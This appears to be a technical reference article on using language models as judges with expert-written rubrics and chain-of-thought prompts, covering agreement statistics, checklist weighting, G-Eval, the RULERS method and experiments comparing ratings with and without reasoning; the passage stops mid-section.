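# Chain-of-thought prompting for expert-criteria ratings by language models, and how reliable the ratings are

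## What a prompted expert rating is and how its reliability is measured

A prompted expert rating is a score that a large language model gives to a piece of work when prompted with criteria that experts wrote. The work may be a school essay, a clinical note or another model's answer. The prompt often also includes an instruction to reason through the criteria before scoring. Researchers and institutions use these ratings because expert graders are slow and costly. Much of the research on the ratings examines how reliable they are.

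Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied a typical case of prompted expert rating in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. A doctor who sees a new patient may face some 3,000 words of earlier notes, which a language model can summarize. To grade these summaries, the researchers gave a model the notes from three to five earlier visits, the summary, the specialty of the doctor who would read it, and a grading guide with nine attributes. Eight attributes are rated from 1 to 5, and the ninth is a yes-or-no rating for stigmatizing language. The researchers used chain-of-thought reasoning, among other components, to design the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025 version) finished an evaluation in about 22 seconds for 5 cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes, at an estimated cost of 50 dollars.

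A model in this role is called an LLM judge, and its grading guide is a rubric, a written set of criteria that usually describes what earns each score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric asks for one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The hospital rubric, printed in full in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), is mostly analytic. A summary earns a 5 for "Thorough" if it omits nothing pertinent or potentially pertinent, a 3 if it has only one pertinent omission, and a 1 if it has more than one. An omission is pertinent if the missing information would prompt someone to act. For example, omitting a consultant's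 request that the family doctor arrange a bone density scan is pertinent, but omitting a scan the consultant had already ordered is only potentially pertinent.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. A rationale is the set of reasons a judge gives for its rating. It may come before or after the score, but reasons written after the score are not a chain of thought. For one summary, the physicians' median score for "Synthesized" (how well the summary draws the facts together) was 2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated it 5 and wrote that it grouped medical themes well. The o3-mini judge rated it 2 and wrote that it grouped its assertions only loosely and gave no integrated account of the acute problem. Croxford and colleagues interpreted this as more careful deliberation by o3-mini. The rationales alone cannot show whether that interpretation is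 correct, because a model can write a sensible explanation that had little to do with the score. Researchers call the match between a rationale and what actually determined the rating faithfulness.

The hospital judge worked pointwise, scoring one item at a time on a scale. In pairwise judgement, the model compares two texts and picks the better one. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) adds a pass-or-fail format, in which the judge flags whether a text contains a defined violation. Results from one format do not always hold in another. A judge that reliably picks the better of two summaries may still score both two points too high, which a pairwise test would not reveal.

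### Origins of the practice

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in a 2022 paper. In 2023, several groups proposed using language models as evaluators. One of the proposed methods, G-Eval, turned criteria into written evaluation steps. That same year, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a substitute for human graders of chatbot answers. Older automatic measures mostly compared a text's wording with that of a reference text, and they did poorly at detecting factual errors or judging clinical relevance.

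Many tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, either by comparing an arithmetic result with the correct number or by running code against tests. Chen and colleagues describe how training on such automatically checkable rewards succeeded in mathematics and coding but left a gap in open-ended work, where no program can determine correctness. Rubrics partly fill that gap, but they do not make an expert's judgement checkable in the same way. The physicians who tested the hospital rubric had to say, for each of 117 summaries, whether the notes gave any opportunity to synthesize information, and they were unanimous on only 8.5% of them. When the criteria allow more than one defensible rating, a condition known as rating indeterminacy, there is no single correct score for even a perfect judge to match.

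### Reliability, agreement, validity and calibration

A judge has low test-retest reliability if it gives a summary a 4 for "Thorough" and then a 2 when it receives the same prompt again under the same settings. Inter-rater agreement compares the scores of different raters, whether two physicians, two models, or a model and a physician. Validity is whether the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random errors, which vary when the same procedure is repeated, reduce reliability, while systematic errors, which repetition does not expose, reduce validity.

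"Consistency" can also mean that ratings hold up under small changes to the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test whether a judge's measurements stay stable when the prompt gains a typing error, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. This is a harder test than repeating an identical prompt, and a judge that passes the easier test could still fail it.

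A model's ratings can be more consistent with each other than with experts' ratings. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* reports a small validation exercise in which GPT-4o and two experts scored 20 abstracts of surgical trials for completeness of reporting. On coefficients where 1 is perfect, the two experts agreed with each other at 0.937 and three runs of the model agreed at 0.907. The model's average scores matched the experts' averages at only 0.71, with a wide confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.86. The contrast is sharper in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4 scored students' clinical statements five times on short scales (0 to 1 or 0 to 2). The prompt contained no examples and told the model to output only the scores. Its test-retest coefficients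 rounded to 1.00, but its scores matched the expert rating 59% of the time.

Agreement with people does not establish validity either. Early work on LLM judges relied mainly on what Chehbouni and colleagues call convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with an accepted one. This evidence is weak if the accepted measure is weak, and they document human ratings that rest on vague instructions and shifting definitions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests validity more directly by varying either the surface of a text or the property being judged. Judges scored 0.945 for staying steady under surface changes but only 0.319 for responding to changes in the property. A simple model given only surface form also reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so a judge could reach respectable agreement on such data without assessing quality.

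Calibration has two senses in this literature. Scale calibration means adjusting a judge's scores to match how experts use the scale, for example by adding a point to every score from a judge that is consistently one point too low. This tendency to score below a reference is called severity. Confidence calibration is the match between a judge's certainty and how often experts agree with it, and adding a point to every score does not improve it. If a judge is 80% sure of each of 100 scores, experts should give the same score about 80 times. The certainty may be stated in the judge's output or derived from its score distribution, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score.

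### The main agreement statistics

Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of essay-grading studies, warns that measures of association like this one can be high when absolute agreement is low. It relies instead on quadratic weighted kappa, as does Hardy's *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of 890 results on short-answer scoring.

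Quadratic weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large gaps more heavily than small ones. For a scale with k possible scores,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here O is the observed share of items that one rater scored i and the other scored j. E is the share expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of scores but assigned them independently of the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, a one-point gap has a weight of 1/16 and a four-point gap has a weight of 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

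The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the rated items. The rest comes from raters, or repeated runs, giving the same item different scores. Two choices between forms of the ICC matter most. The first is whether to count a constant offset between raters as error, as the absolute-agreement form does, or ignore it, as the consistency form does. The second is whether to measure the reliability of one rater's scores or of the mean of several raters' scores. The ICC for the mean is higher whenever the raters agree better than chance.

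Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The user chooses a distance function, which sets how much disagreement a given gap between ratings represents. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) favours alpha partly because it can be used with missing ratings and different kinds of scale. Alpha can also measure how consistent a single judge is across repeated runs, as in *Rating Roulette* (2025).

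### A worked example

Experts give five texts the scores 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. A judge gives the same texts 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The judge ranks the texts as the experts do but scores each one a point lower.

Since each pair of scores differs by one point, the average squared gap is 1. Pairing every expert score with every judge score gives 25 combinations, and their average squared gap is 3.08. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.08, or about 0.68. (The divisor in the weights cancels out.) The other statistics range from perfect to worse than chance:

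| Statistic | Value | Effect of the one-point offset |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | None |
| ICC, single rater, consistency | 1.00 | None |
| ICC, single rater, absolute agreement | 0.72 | Counts as error |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.68 | Counts as five small errors |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.65 | Counts as five small errors |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered categories | −0.18 | Counts as five complete misses |
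| Exact agreement | 0% | Counts as five complete misses |

Correlation is unaffected by the judge's constant offset. Exact agreement does not reflect its perfect ranking, and would also be zero for a judge that scored at random and happened to miss every time. Weighted kappa is lowered by the error but does not show what kind of error it is. A second judge that gave 3, 4, 3, 3 and 5 would have almost the same weighted kappa, 0.65, though it is too high on two texts, too low on one and right on two. Adding a point to every score would make the first judge perfect, but no constant adjustment would correct all of the second judge's errors.

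How much the gap in scores matters depends on how the scores are used. If 3 is the pass mark, the first judge fails two texts that the experts would pass. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, reports the average gap in points and the agreement on pass or fail alongside the correlation.

### How the same coefficients mislead in real studies

The hospital study found a result similar to the example. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and the open-weight model Mixtral 8×22B had nearly equal ICCs against the physicians, 0.730 and 0.733, but their alphas were 0.574 and 0.429. GPT-4o's median difference from the physicians was 0, and Mixtral's was one point in the lenient direction. The study used the consistency form of the ICC, so this offset barely affected it.

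The ICC was also an average form, which raises the figures for both models. The standard conversion to a single-rater value gives about 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for Mixtral. GPT-4o's converted ICC is almost identical to its alpha, which suggests that averaging explains nearly all of the difference between the two coefficients. For Mixtral a gap of 0.15 remains, most likely because of the offset. For five of the physicians rating "Thorough", the conversion likewise lowers the ICC from 0.793 to 0.43, close to their alpha of 0.421. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports both forms for its human raters, with individual values of 0.492 to 0.545 and acceptable averaged values. A judge that replaces one physician should be compared with the single-rater figure.

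Averaging the experts' ratings before comparing them with a judge's can also hide the judge's disagreement with each expert. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) describes two people who score a text 4 and 8. A judge that answers 6 matches their mean exactly but agrees with neither of them. The paper's remedy is to compute agreement with each person separately and then average the results. Croxford and colleagues' best ICC, 0.818 for o3-mini, measures agreement between the median of seven physicians' ratings and the median of seven runs of the judge. They also substituted the judge for individual physicians, and the panel's reliability did not change significantly.

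Every chance-corrected coefficient also depends on how much the rated items differ. If the experts in the worked example had scored their texts 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the judge had again been one point lower throughout, weighted kappa would fall from 0.68 to 0.32 even though the judge's error was the same. In the hospital data, most summaries scored near the top for "Comprehensible" and none received a 1, and the physicians' alpha there was only 0.146. *MAASAI* (2026) notes that a low alpha indicates that scores are hard to reproduce and does not necessarily mean that they are far apart. Stadler and colleagues chose another coefficient, Gwet's AC, because it is less likely to fall sharply when most items receive the same score.

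*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured how strong this dependence can be. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten elements, and the correct verdict on every element was known in advance. Zhu computed KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items that doesn't require correct answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a marker that made no errors would have looked just as unreliable. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

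The result matters for the common rule that a reliability of 0.7 is good enough. Choi and colleagues apply that threshold to a related coefficient and treat a lower value as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that their coefficient also rises and falls with the variety of the samples. The objection is sound and applies equally to high values, since mixing excellent texts with terrible ones in the test set can raise a judge's coefficient above 0.7. Comparing several judges on the same items avoids most of this problem.

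Averaging agreement across criteria can also hide poor agreement on one of them. Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges of German clinical texts under several prompts. For summaries of clinical reports, agreement with the experts on Gwet's coefficient ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 when averaged over all criteria, but from −0.14 to 0.91 on clinical utility alone.

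## How expert criteria become reasoning steps in a prompt

The first draft of the expert criteria that an LLM judge reasons through may not come from an expert. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The developers drew their first criteria from online guides to good practice and found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts, who edited the draft and compared the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's scores. Where the experts disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, refined the scales or added context. The experts could not rerun the judge on the new wording during the session, so they made only small changes. When the team later asked experts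 to rate whole conversations, the task was so tedious that the developers took it over.

Criteria that experts write from scratch are more specific. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people wrote criteria for AI answers in their field. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. For advice on breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for both fibre and protein. A lay user asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. GPT-4o wrote that the explanation should assess the added sugars and their potential impact in detail. A judge can check an answer against the dietitian's thresholds, but to apply GPT-4o's criterion it must decide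 how much sugar is too much.

Before seeing any answers, the models wrote an average of 10 criteria on dietary information, twice as many as the dietitians, but these mostly restated the prompt. None of the models' criteria called for follow-up questions to the user, while the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria on this. Some of the models' criteria also conflicted with the dietitians'. For example, one model required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid that term. The prompt was short and plain, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap. The study compared only the criteria and did not test whether a judge rates more accurately with the experts' version.

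*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) measured the share of model-written criteria that matched human-written ones for the same task. Averaged over five models and two kinds of prompt, the share was about 87% for both chatbot conversations and assistant answers, 68% for biomedical summaries and 55% for news summaries. (The paper's text names biomedical summaries as the weakest case, but its table puts news summaries lower.) Even when the models applied the human criteria to biomedical summaries, their scores correlated with human scores at less than 0.3.

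Experts also change their criteria once they start grading. Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. The dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be until they had read three answers, and then wrote 4.2 on average. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet only after an answer had recommended it. Some of this drift is learning, but some may come from the particular answers they read. After reading the answers, experts, lay users and models all began to write criteria about features the answers already had, such as bulleted lists. Criteria written before any grading are therefore likely to miss things experts care about, while later ones partly reflect the answers the experts happened to read.

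### From an overall score to described scores

Suppose a family doctor will read a summary of a 71-year-old man's last three visits. In March, a cardiologist prescribed apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat and asked the family doctor to repeat a kidney test in three months. In May, an emergency doctor saw the man after a fall, recorded low blood pressure and halved his dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. In June, his dizziness had gone and he was taking ibuprofen every day for knee pain. No note mentions a repeat kidney test. The summary reads:

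> Irregular heartbeat, on apixaban. Fell in May because of low blood pressure; lisinopril halved. Dizziness resolved. Takes ibuprofen daily for knee pain.

The summary omits the kidney test. It presents low blood pressure as the cause of the fall, a claim that is not in the notes. It also lists apixaban and ibuprofen without warning that taking them together raises the risk of bleeding.

A holistic prompt might ask the judge to think about the summary's accuracy and usefulness and then rate its overall quality from 1 to 5. One judge could reason that the summary is short and covers every visit and give it a 4, while another could reason that a missed test is dangerous and give it a 2. Both would have followed the prompt, because the experts chose the topic and the scale but left the model to decide which faults count and how much.

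Describing what earns each score (anchoring the scale) removes some of that freedom. On the hospital rubric's scale for "Thorough", the missing kidney test would limit this summary to a 3. The judge must still detect that nobody has done the test yet.

Score descriptions can also omit a criterion that the judge is supposed to apply. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) includes a prompt for a judge to compare an answer with a reference on both content and writing style. The prompt describes each score from 0 to 4 only in terms of relevance, accuracy and omissions, so the judge has no description to follow when the content is perfect but the style is wrong.

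Many chain-of-thought prompts add an order of work to the descriptions. A prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), for scoring children's stories, has five steps:

1. Identify the narrative and evaluate its clarity.
2. Evaluate how the narrative develops.
3. Evaluate organization and coherence.
4. Evaluate language use and mechanics.
5. Assign a holistic score from 0 to 4 based on the analysis.

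The steps make it harder for the judge to skip a topic, but they include no rule for combining the four evaluations. If a story is clear but full of spelling mistakes, the judge must decide how much each matters, guided only by the rubric's general descriptions.

### G-Eval

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had the model write its own evaluation steps. The prompt gave the task and one criterion, such as a definition of coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and ended with the words "Evaluation Steps:". For coherence, the model continued with instructions to read the article and identify its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. To rate a summary, the researchers gave the model the prompt, these steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form to complete with "scores ONLY".

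Liu and colleagues call the steps in G-Eval a chain of thought, but the model writes them from the criterion alone, before it sees the summary. It then scores the summary without writing any reasoning about it. G-Eval is therefore mainly a test of more detailed instructions.

Its other contribution was a way of calculating the score. Liu and colleagues noticed that models often gave most texts the same whole number, such as 3, which produced many ties. They replaced the single number with a weighted sum over all possible scores,

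$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

where p(sᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to score sᵢ. If a judge gives the clinical summary a 2 with probability 0.1, a 3 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.6, the result is 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.5. GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities at the time, so the researchers ran it 20 times on each text and used the share of runs that gave each score.

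On a benchmark of news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation (a measure of how closely two rankings match) of 0.514 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.500 without the generated steps and 0.502 without the probability weighting, so each component added little. GPT-4 also gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to human-written ones, even when human judges preferred the latter.

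Researchers still use the weighted score. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates AI responses from 0 to 100, and if it puts 60% probability on 30 and 40% on 40, the score is 34. Weighted scores rank texts more finely than whole numbers do, but they don't show how uncertain the judge was. An even split between 2 and 5 also gives 3.5, although the judge is much less certain than in the clinical example.

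### Worked examples

Experts can also show the judge how they apply a rubric. *CoTAL* (2025), a method for scoring students' classroom answers, includes sample answers in the prompt, each with written reasoning and a score. In one sample, a student answers "No" to a question about comparing two engineering designs. The written reasoning is that this answer shows the student understands the designs cannot be compared, which ties the answer to an item in the rubric. The researchers then look for "sticking points", answers that the model scores wrongly, write reasoning that corrects the mistake, and add these cases to the prompt. They also balance the examples so that each score is fairly represented.

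For the clinical summary, an expert might add an example of another summary that left out a request for a blood test, with a note explaining why the omission is pertinent. The example gives the expert's judgement on a borderline case that the rubric doesn't mention, but the model must still decide whether a kidney test is a similar case.

Models do not always follow the pattern in the prompt's examples. In *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (2024), every example that earned a point cited evidence from the student's answer, yet the model sometimes awarded points without citing any. It also used the same piece of evidence for two separate points. A researcher who reviewed the 22 disagreements between the model and the human scorer sided with the model in only 3. In some of the other disagreements, the model's explanations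 exposed weaknesses in the rubric.

Simpler examples give only the correct verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested such examples on university chemistry answers in *Autorubric*, an open-source program for rubric scoring. Gemini 3 Flash made 80.7% of 819 yes-or-no decisions correctly with five examples and 78.0% with none. The examples corrected 54 wrong decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong. On a set of chatbot conversations, removing three examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Each setting ran only once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

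### Checklists and their weights

A checklist turns an atomic rubric into a list of questions for the judge. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes several ways to write one. CheckEval breaks high-level criteria into questions, adds variety and filters the list. In TICK, a model writes the questions from the instruction that the rated text was meant to follow. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prints a TICK-style prompt, which asks for two to eight precise questions, each worded so that "yes" means success. The prompt also tells the model to reuse the instruction's phrasing where it can. This keeps the questions concrete but encourages the restating that Szymanski and colleagues found in model-written criteria.

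The simplest score is the share of questions with a "yes". *MARCA* (2026), a benchmark of web search in English and Portuguese, uses this rule with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It treats every question as equally important. Autorubric lets experts assign weights, including negative ones for faults. If at least one weight is positive, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{W_+}\right)$$

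Here wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, vᵢ is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if not, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. Clipping turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 1 into 1.

An expert might write these questions for the clinical summary:

| Question | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name every current drug? | 1 | Yes |
| Does it state recent dose changes? | 1 | Yes |
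| Does it include every open request to the family doctor? | 3 | No |
| Do the notes support every statement? | 3 | Depends on "because" |
| Does it warn of risky drug combinations? | 2 | No |

A lenient judge accepts "because of low blood pressure" as a fair reading of the notes, and a strict judge does not. With equal weights, the lenient judge gives the summary 0.6 and the strict judge gives it 0.4. With the expert's weights, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2. If the expert instead treats unsupported statements as a fault with a weight of −3, the positive weights add up to 7, and the scores become 2/7 (0.29) and 0. The expert's weights reflect the view that a missed request matters more than a missing dose, but they also make the score more sensitive to how the model reads one word.

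Experts do not always state their weights. For the chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch had only the criteria and the total marks from teaching assistants, so they used regression to estimate each criterion's weight. The estimates were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks on three of the four questions. When graders follow a points scheme this closely, researchers can recover it from past marks.

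*AutoChecklist* (2026), a software package for building checklists, presents yes-or-no answers as a way to avoid the subjectivity of numerical scales. Autorubric's results support this only in part, and suggest that splitting a judgement into questions helps most when each question has a checkable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied the same 931 expert-written criteria to reports from three AI research tools and agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. They disagreed on about 14% to 15% of criteria about listing items or depth of coverage, and on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis.

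A yes-or-no question loses information about some qualities, so Autorubric also allows graded levels and unordered categories. On 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label exactly in 87% of cases for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases but was within one level in 85% to 93%. This gap does not prove that the yes-or-no format is more reliable, because such questions are easier to match by chance and the set included only one. Autorubric scores each criterion in a separate request to the model and accepts "cannot assess" as a verdict. The user decides whether a criterion with that verdict is left out of the total or counts against the text.

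### RULERS and evidence-first scoring

In an evidence-first design, the judge must find support in the text before choosing a score. Evidence-centred design, a method from educational testing, does this by separating the skill being tested, the task that brings it out, and the features of an answer that count as evidence. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* applies this method to an essay-scoring prompt, which tells the judge to identify the observable features listed in the evidence rules before setting the score. The prompt alone cannot ensure that the judge has found those features.

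*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that checks the evidence. Its procedure, RULERS, leaves the judge model unchanged and has three stages.

Before any scoring, a model converts the experts' rubric into a detailed specification that lists the traits to score, descriptions of score levels, checklist items and rules about evidence. The prompt describes the model as "a RUBRIC COMPILER, not a rubric author" and prohibits it from inventing a new scoring system. The program then locks the specification so that every text in the task is scored against the same wording.

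This conversion is an interpretation. One rubric for argumentative essays gives a single score from 1 to 6, and the model divided it into four traits: position, evidence, organization and language. When Hong and colleagues repeated the conversion three times with GPT-4o, an average of only 0.33 of the 20 checklist items lacked support in that rubric. The evidence rules varied more. For a rubric on summaries, an average of 11.7 items required a quoted sentence, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking the checklist keeps one version in use but does not show that the experts would choose it. If their criteria change after they have read some texts, someone must redo the conversion.

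In the scoring stage, the program divides the text into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. It must support its marks with word-for-word quotes, and the program checks that each quote occurs in the sentence the judge cited. A criterion such as coherence may need a whole paragraph as evidence. If no quote could settle a mark, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the text for a human. It also briefly explains why each trait should not be rated one level higher or lower. The prompt tells the judge not to write a long chain of thought, so its reasoning consists of the completed form.

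For each trait k, the program adds up the marks dⱼ and divides by the highest possible total,

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{c_j \in C_k} d_j}{2\,|C_k|}$$

where Cₖ is the set of checklist items for that trait. It then converts the result to the trait's scale and rounds it.

Applied to the five questions about the clinical summary, treated as one trait, an evidence-first judge would proceed like this:

1. It quotes the three drug names and the phrase "lisinopril halved", and gives both of those items a 2.
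2. It quotes the cardiologist's request from the notes, finds no matching sentence in the summary, and gives the item a 0. (A summary has no sentence to quote for something it omits, so the evidence must come from the notes.)
3. It sets "because of low blood pressure" beside the emergency note, which records the fall and the low pressure separately, and gives the item a 1.
4. It quotes the two sentences that mention apixaban and ibuprofen, finds no warning, and gives the item a 0.

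The marks add up to 5 out of 10, or 0.5, which is a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The program can confirm that every quote is real, but not that the causal claim deserves a 1 rather than a 0, or that the judge found every open request in the notes. A reviewer can now see where the judge made those decisions.

The last stage adjusts the result to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression model combines the trait scores with other signals, such as the judge's confidence, into a value z. RULERS then matches ranks,

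$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big)$$

and rounds to a valid score. F_Z(z) is the share of the 200 texts with a value no higher than z, and F_Y⁻¹ finds the human score at the same rank. If the clinical summary lies 30% of the way up the judge's ranking, and the experts' score at that point is 2, its 3 becomes a 2. Expert judgement thus enters a second time, through past scores.

### How well RULERS works

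Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four simpler methods, using four models from 2024 as judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B). Each model scored one text at a time. The texts came from four datasets: argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0), essays by learners of English (DREsS), short texts generated from structured data (WebNLG) and summaries (SummHF). RULERS had the highest quadratic weighted kappa in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. The two exceptions were the summaries scored by the Llama models, where CheckEval did better.

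These comparisons favour RULERS, because only RULERS had the 200 human scores. The researchers therefore gave the simpler methods the same adjustment in a further test with GPT-4o mini:

| Dataset | Direct score | Direct score, adjusted | CheckEval, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| DREsS | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| WebNLG | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
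| SummHF | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

RULERS keeps a large lead on the two essay datasets, but on the other two its lead over the better of the adjusted methods is about the size of the statistical error or smaller. With 100 human scores instead of 200, the adjusted direct score was ahead of RULERS on the summaries, 0.37 to 0.34.

Some of RULERS's lead on essays may come from essay length rather than better reasoning about the rubric. In the essay that Hong and colleagues work through, the regression's inputs include its length. People often give longer essays higher marks, and the adjusted versions of the simpler methods used only those methods' final scores. No published test removes length from RULERS, so how much length contributes to the lead is unknown.

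The researchers did remove other parts. Without the quotes and their verification, kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.05, which is mostly within the margin of error. Letting the judge reinterpret the raw rubric each time lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.07, and omitting the final matching of ranks lowered it by 0.04 to 0.11. The evidence requirement seems to help people check a score more than it improves agreement with human graders. It also takes computation. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens (units of text) per argumentative essay, compared with 1,400 for a direct score.

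Hong and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a rubric affects the scores. They gave GPT-4o mini each rubric in its original form, with the order reversed, and in a paraphrase. They illustrate the paraphrase by changing "crystal clear and completely logical" to "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". They report that RULERS stayed relatively stable across the three versions, while methods that depend more directly on the raw rubric shifted more, but they show these results only in a chart. The difference was smaller on WebNLG, whose rubric is short and simple. Scoring each trait separately also gave fairly stable results, which they attribute to that method's adjustment of its final scores. RULERS adjusts its scores too, so the test cannot separate the effect of a locked specification from that of fitting the results to human scores.

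## Experiments that compare ratings with and without written reasoning

Researchers can test whether written reasoning helps by having an LLM judge rate the same text twice on the same criteria, once reasoning before it scores and once giving only the score. They have run such comparisons since 2023, with conflicting results. Reasoning usually helps when a small model must choose between two texts, or when the judge can find an error by working through an answer. Results are mixed when the judge scores one text at a time on a scale, the usual format for expert ratings.

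### Early comparisons with ChatGPT

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) to rate news summaries and chatbot replies on four qualities each. The criteria stayed the same while the request at the end of the prompt changed. One version demanded only a number, as G-Eval does. Another asked an open question, such as how coherent the summary was on the given scale. The other two asked for a rating followed by an explanation, or for an analysis followed by a rating. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each prompt and averaged the ratings. These are some of the Pearson correlations with human ratings:

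| Quality | Number only | Open question | Rating, then explanation | Analysis, then rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Relevance of summaries | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Engagingness of replies | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Groundedness of replies | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The number-only prompt did worst on almost every quality, but reasoning does not explain all of the other prompts' gains. When the question left the answer format open, ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number, yet those numbers matched human ratings better than the ones from the number-only prompt. When the rating came before the explanation, the explanation could not have influenced it, because a language model generates text in order. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation leads ChatGPT to choose ratings that are easier to explain.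 Some of the apparent benefit of chain of thought may therefore come from the wording of the request.

When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness) or put new instructions before the task, correlations barely changed for the prompts that asked for reasons but fell for G-Eval. Chiang and Lee advised always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyse its ratings.

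### The judgement-distribution study

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) give almost the opposite advice in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and three much smaller open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which is specialized for evaluation. Each prompt asked for either a brief explanation followed by a judgement or a judgement alone.

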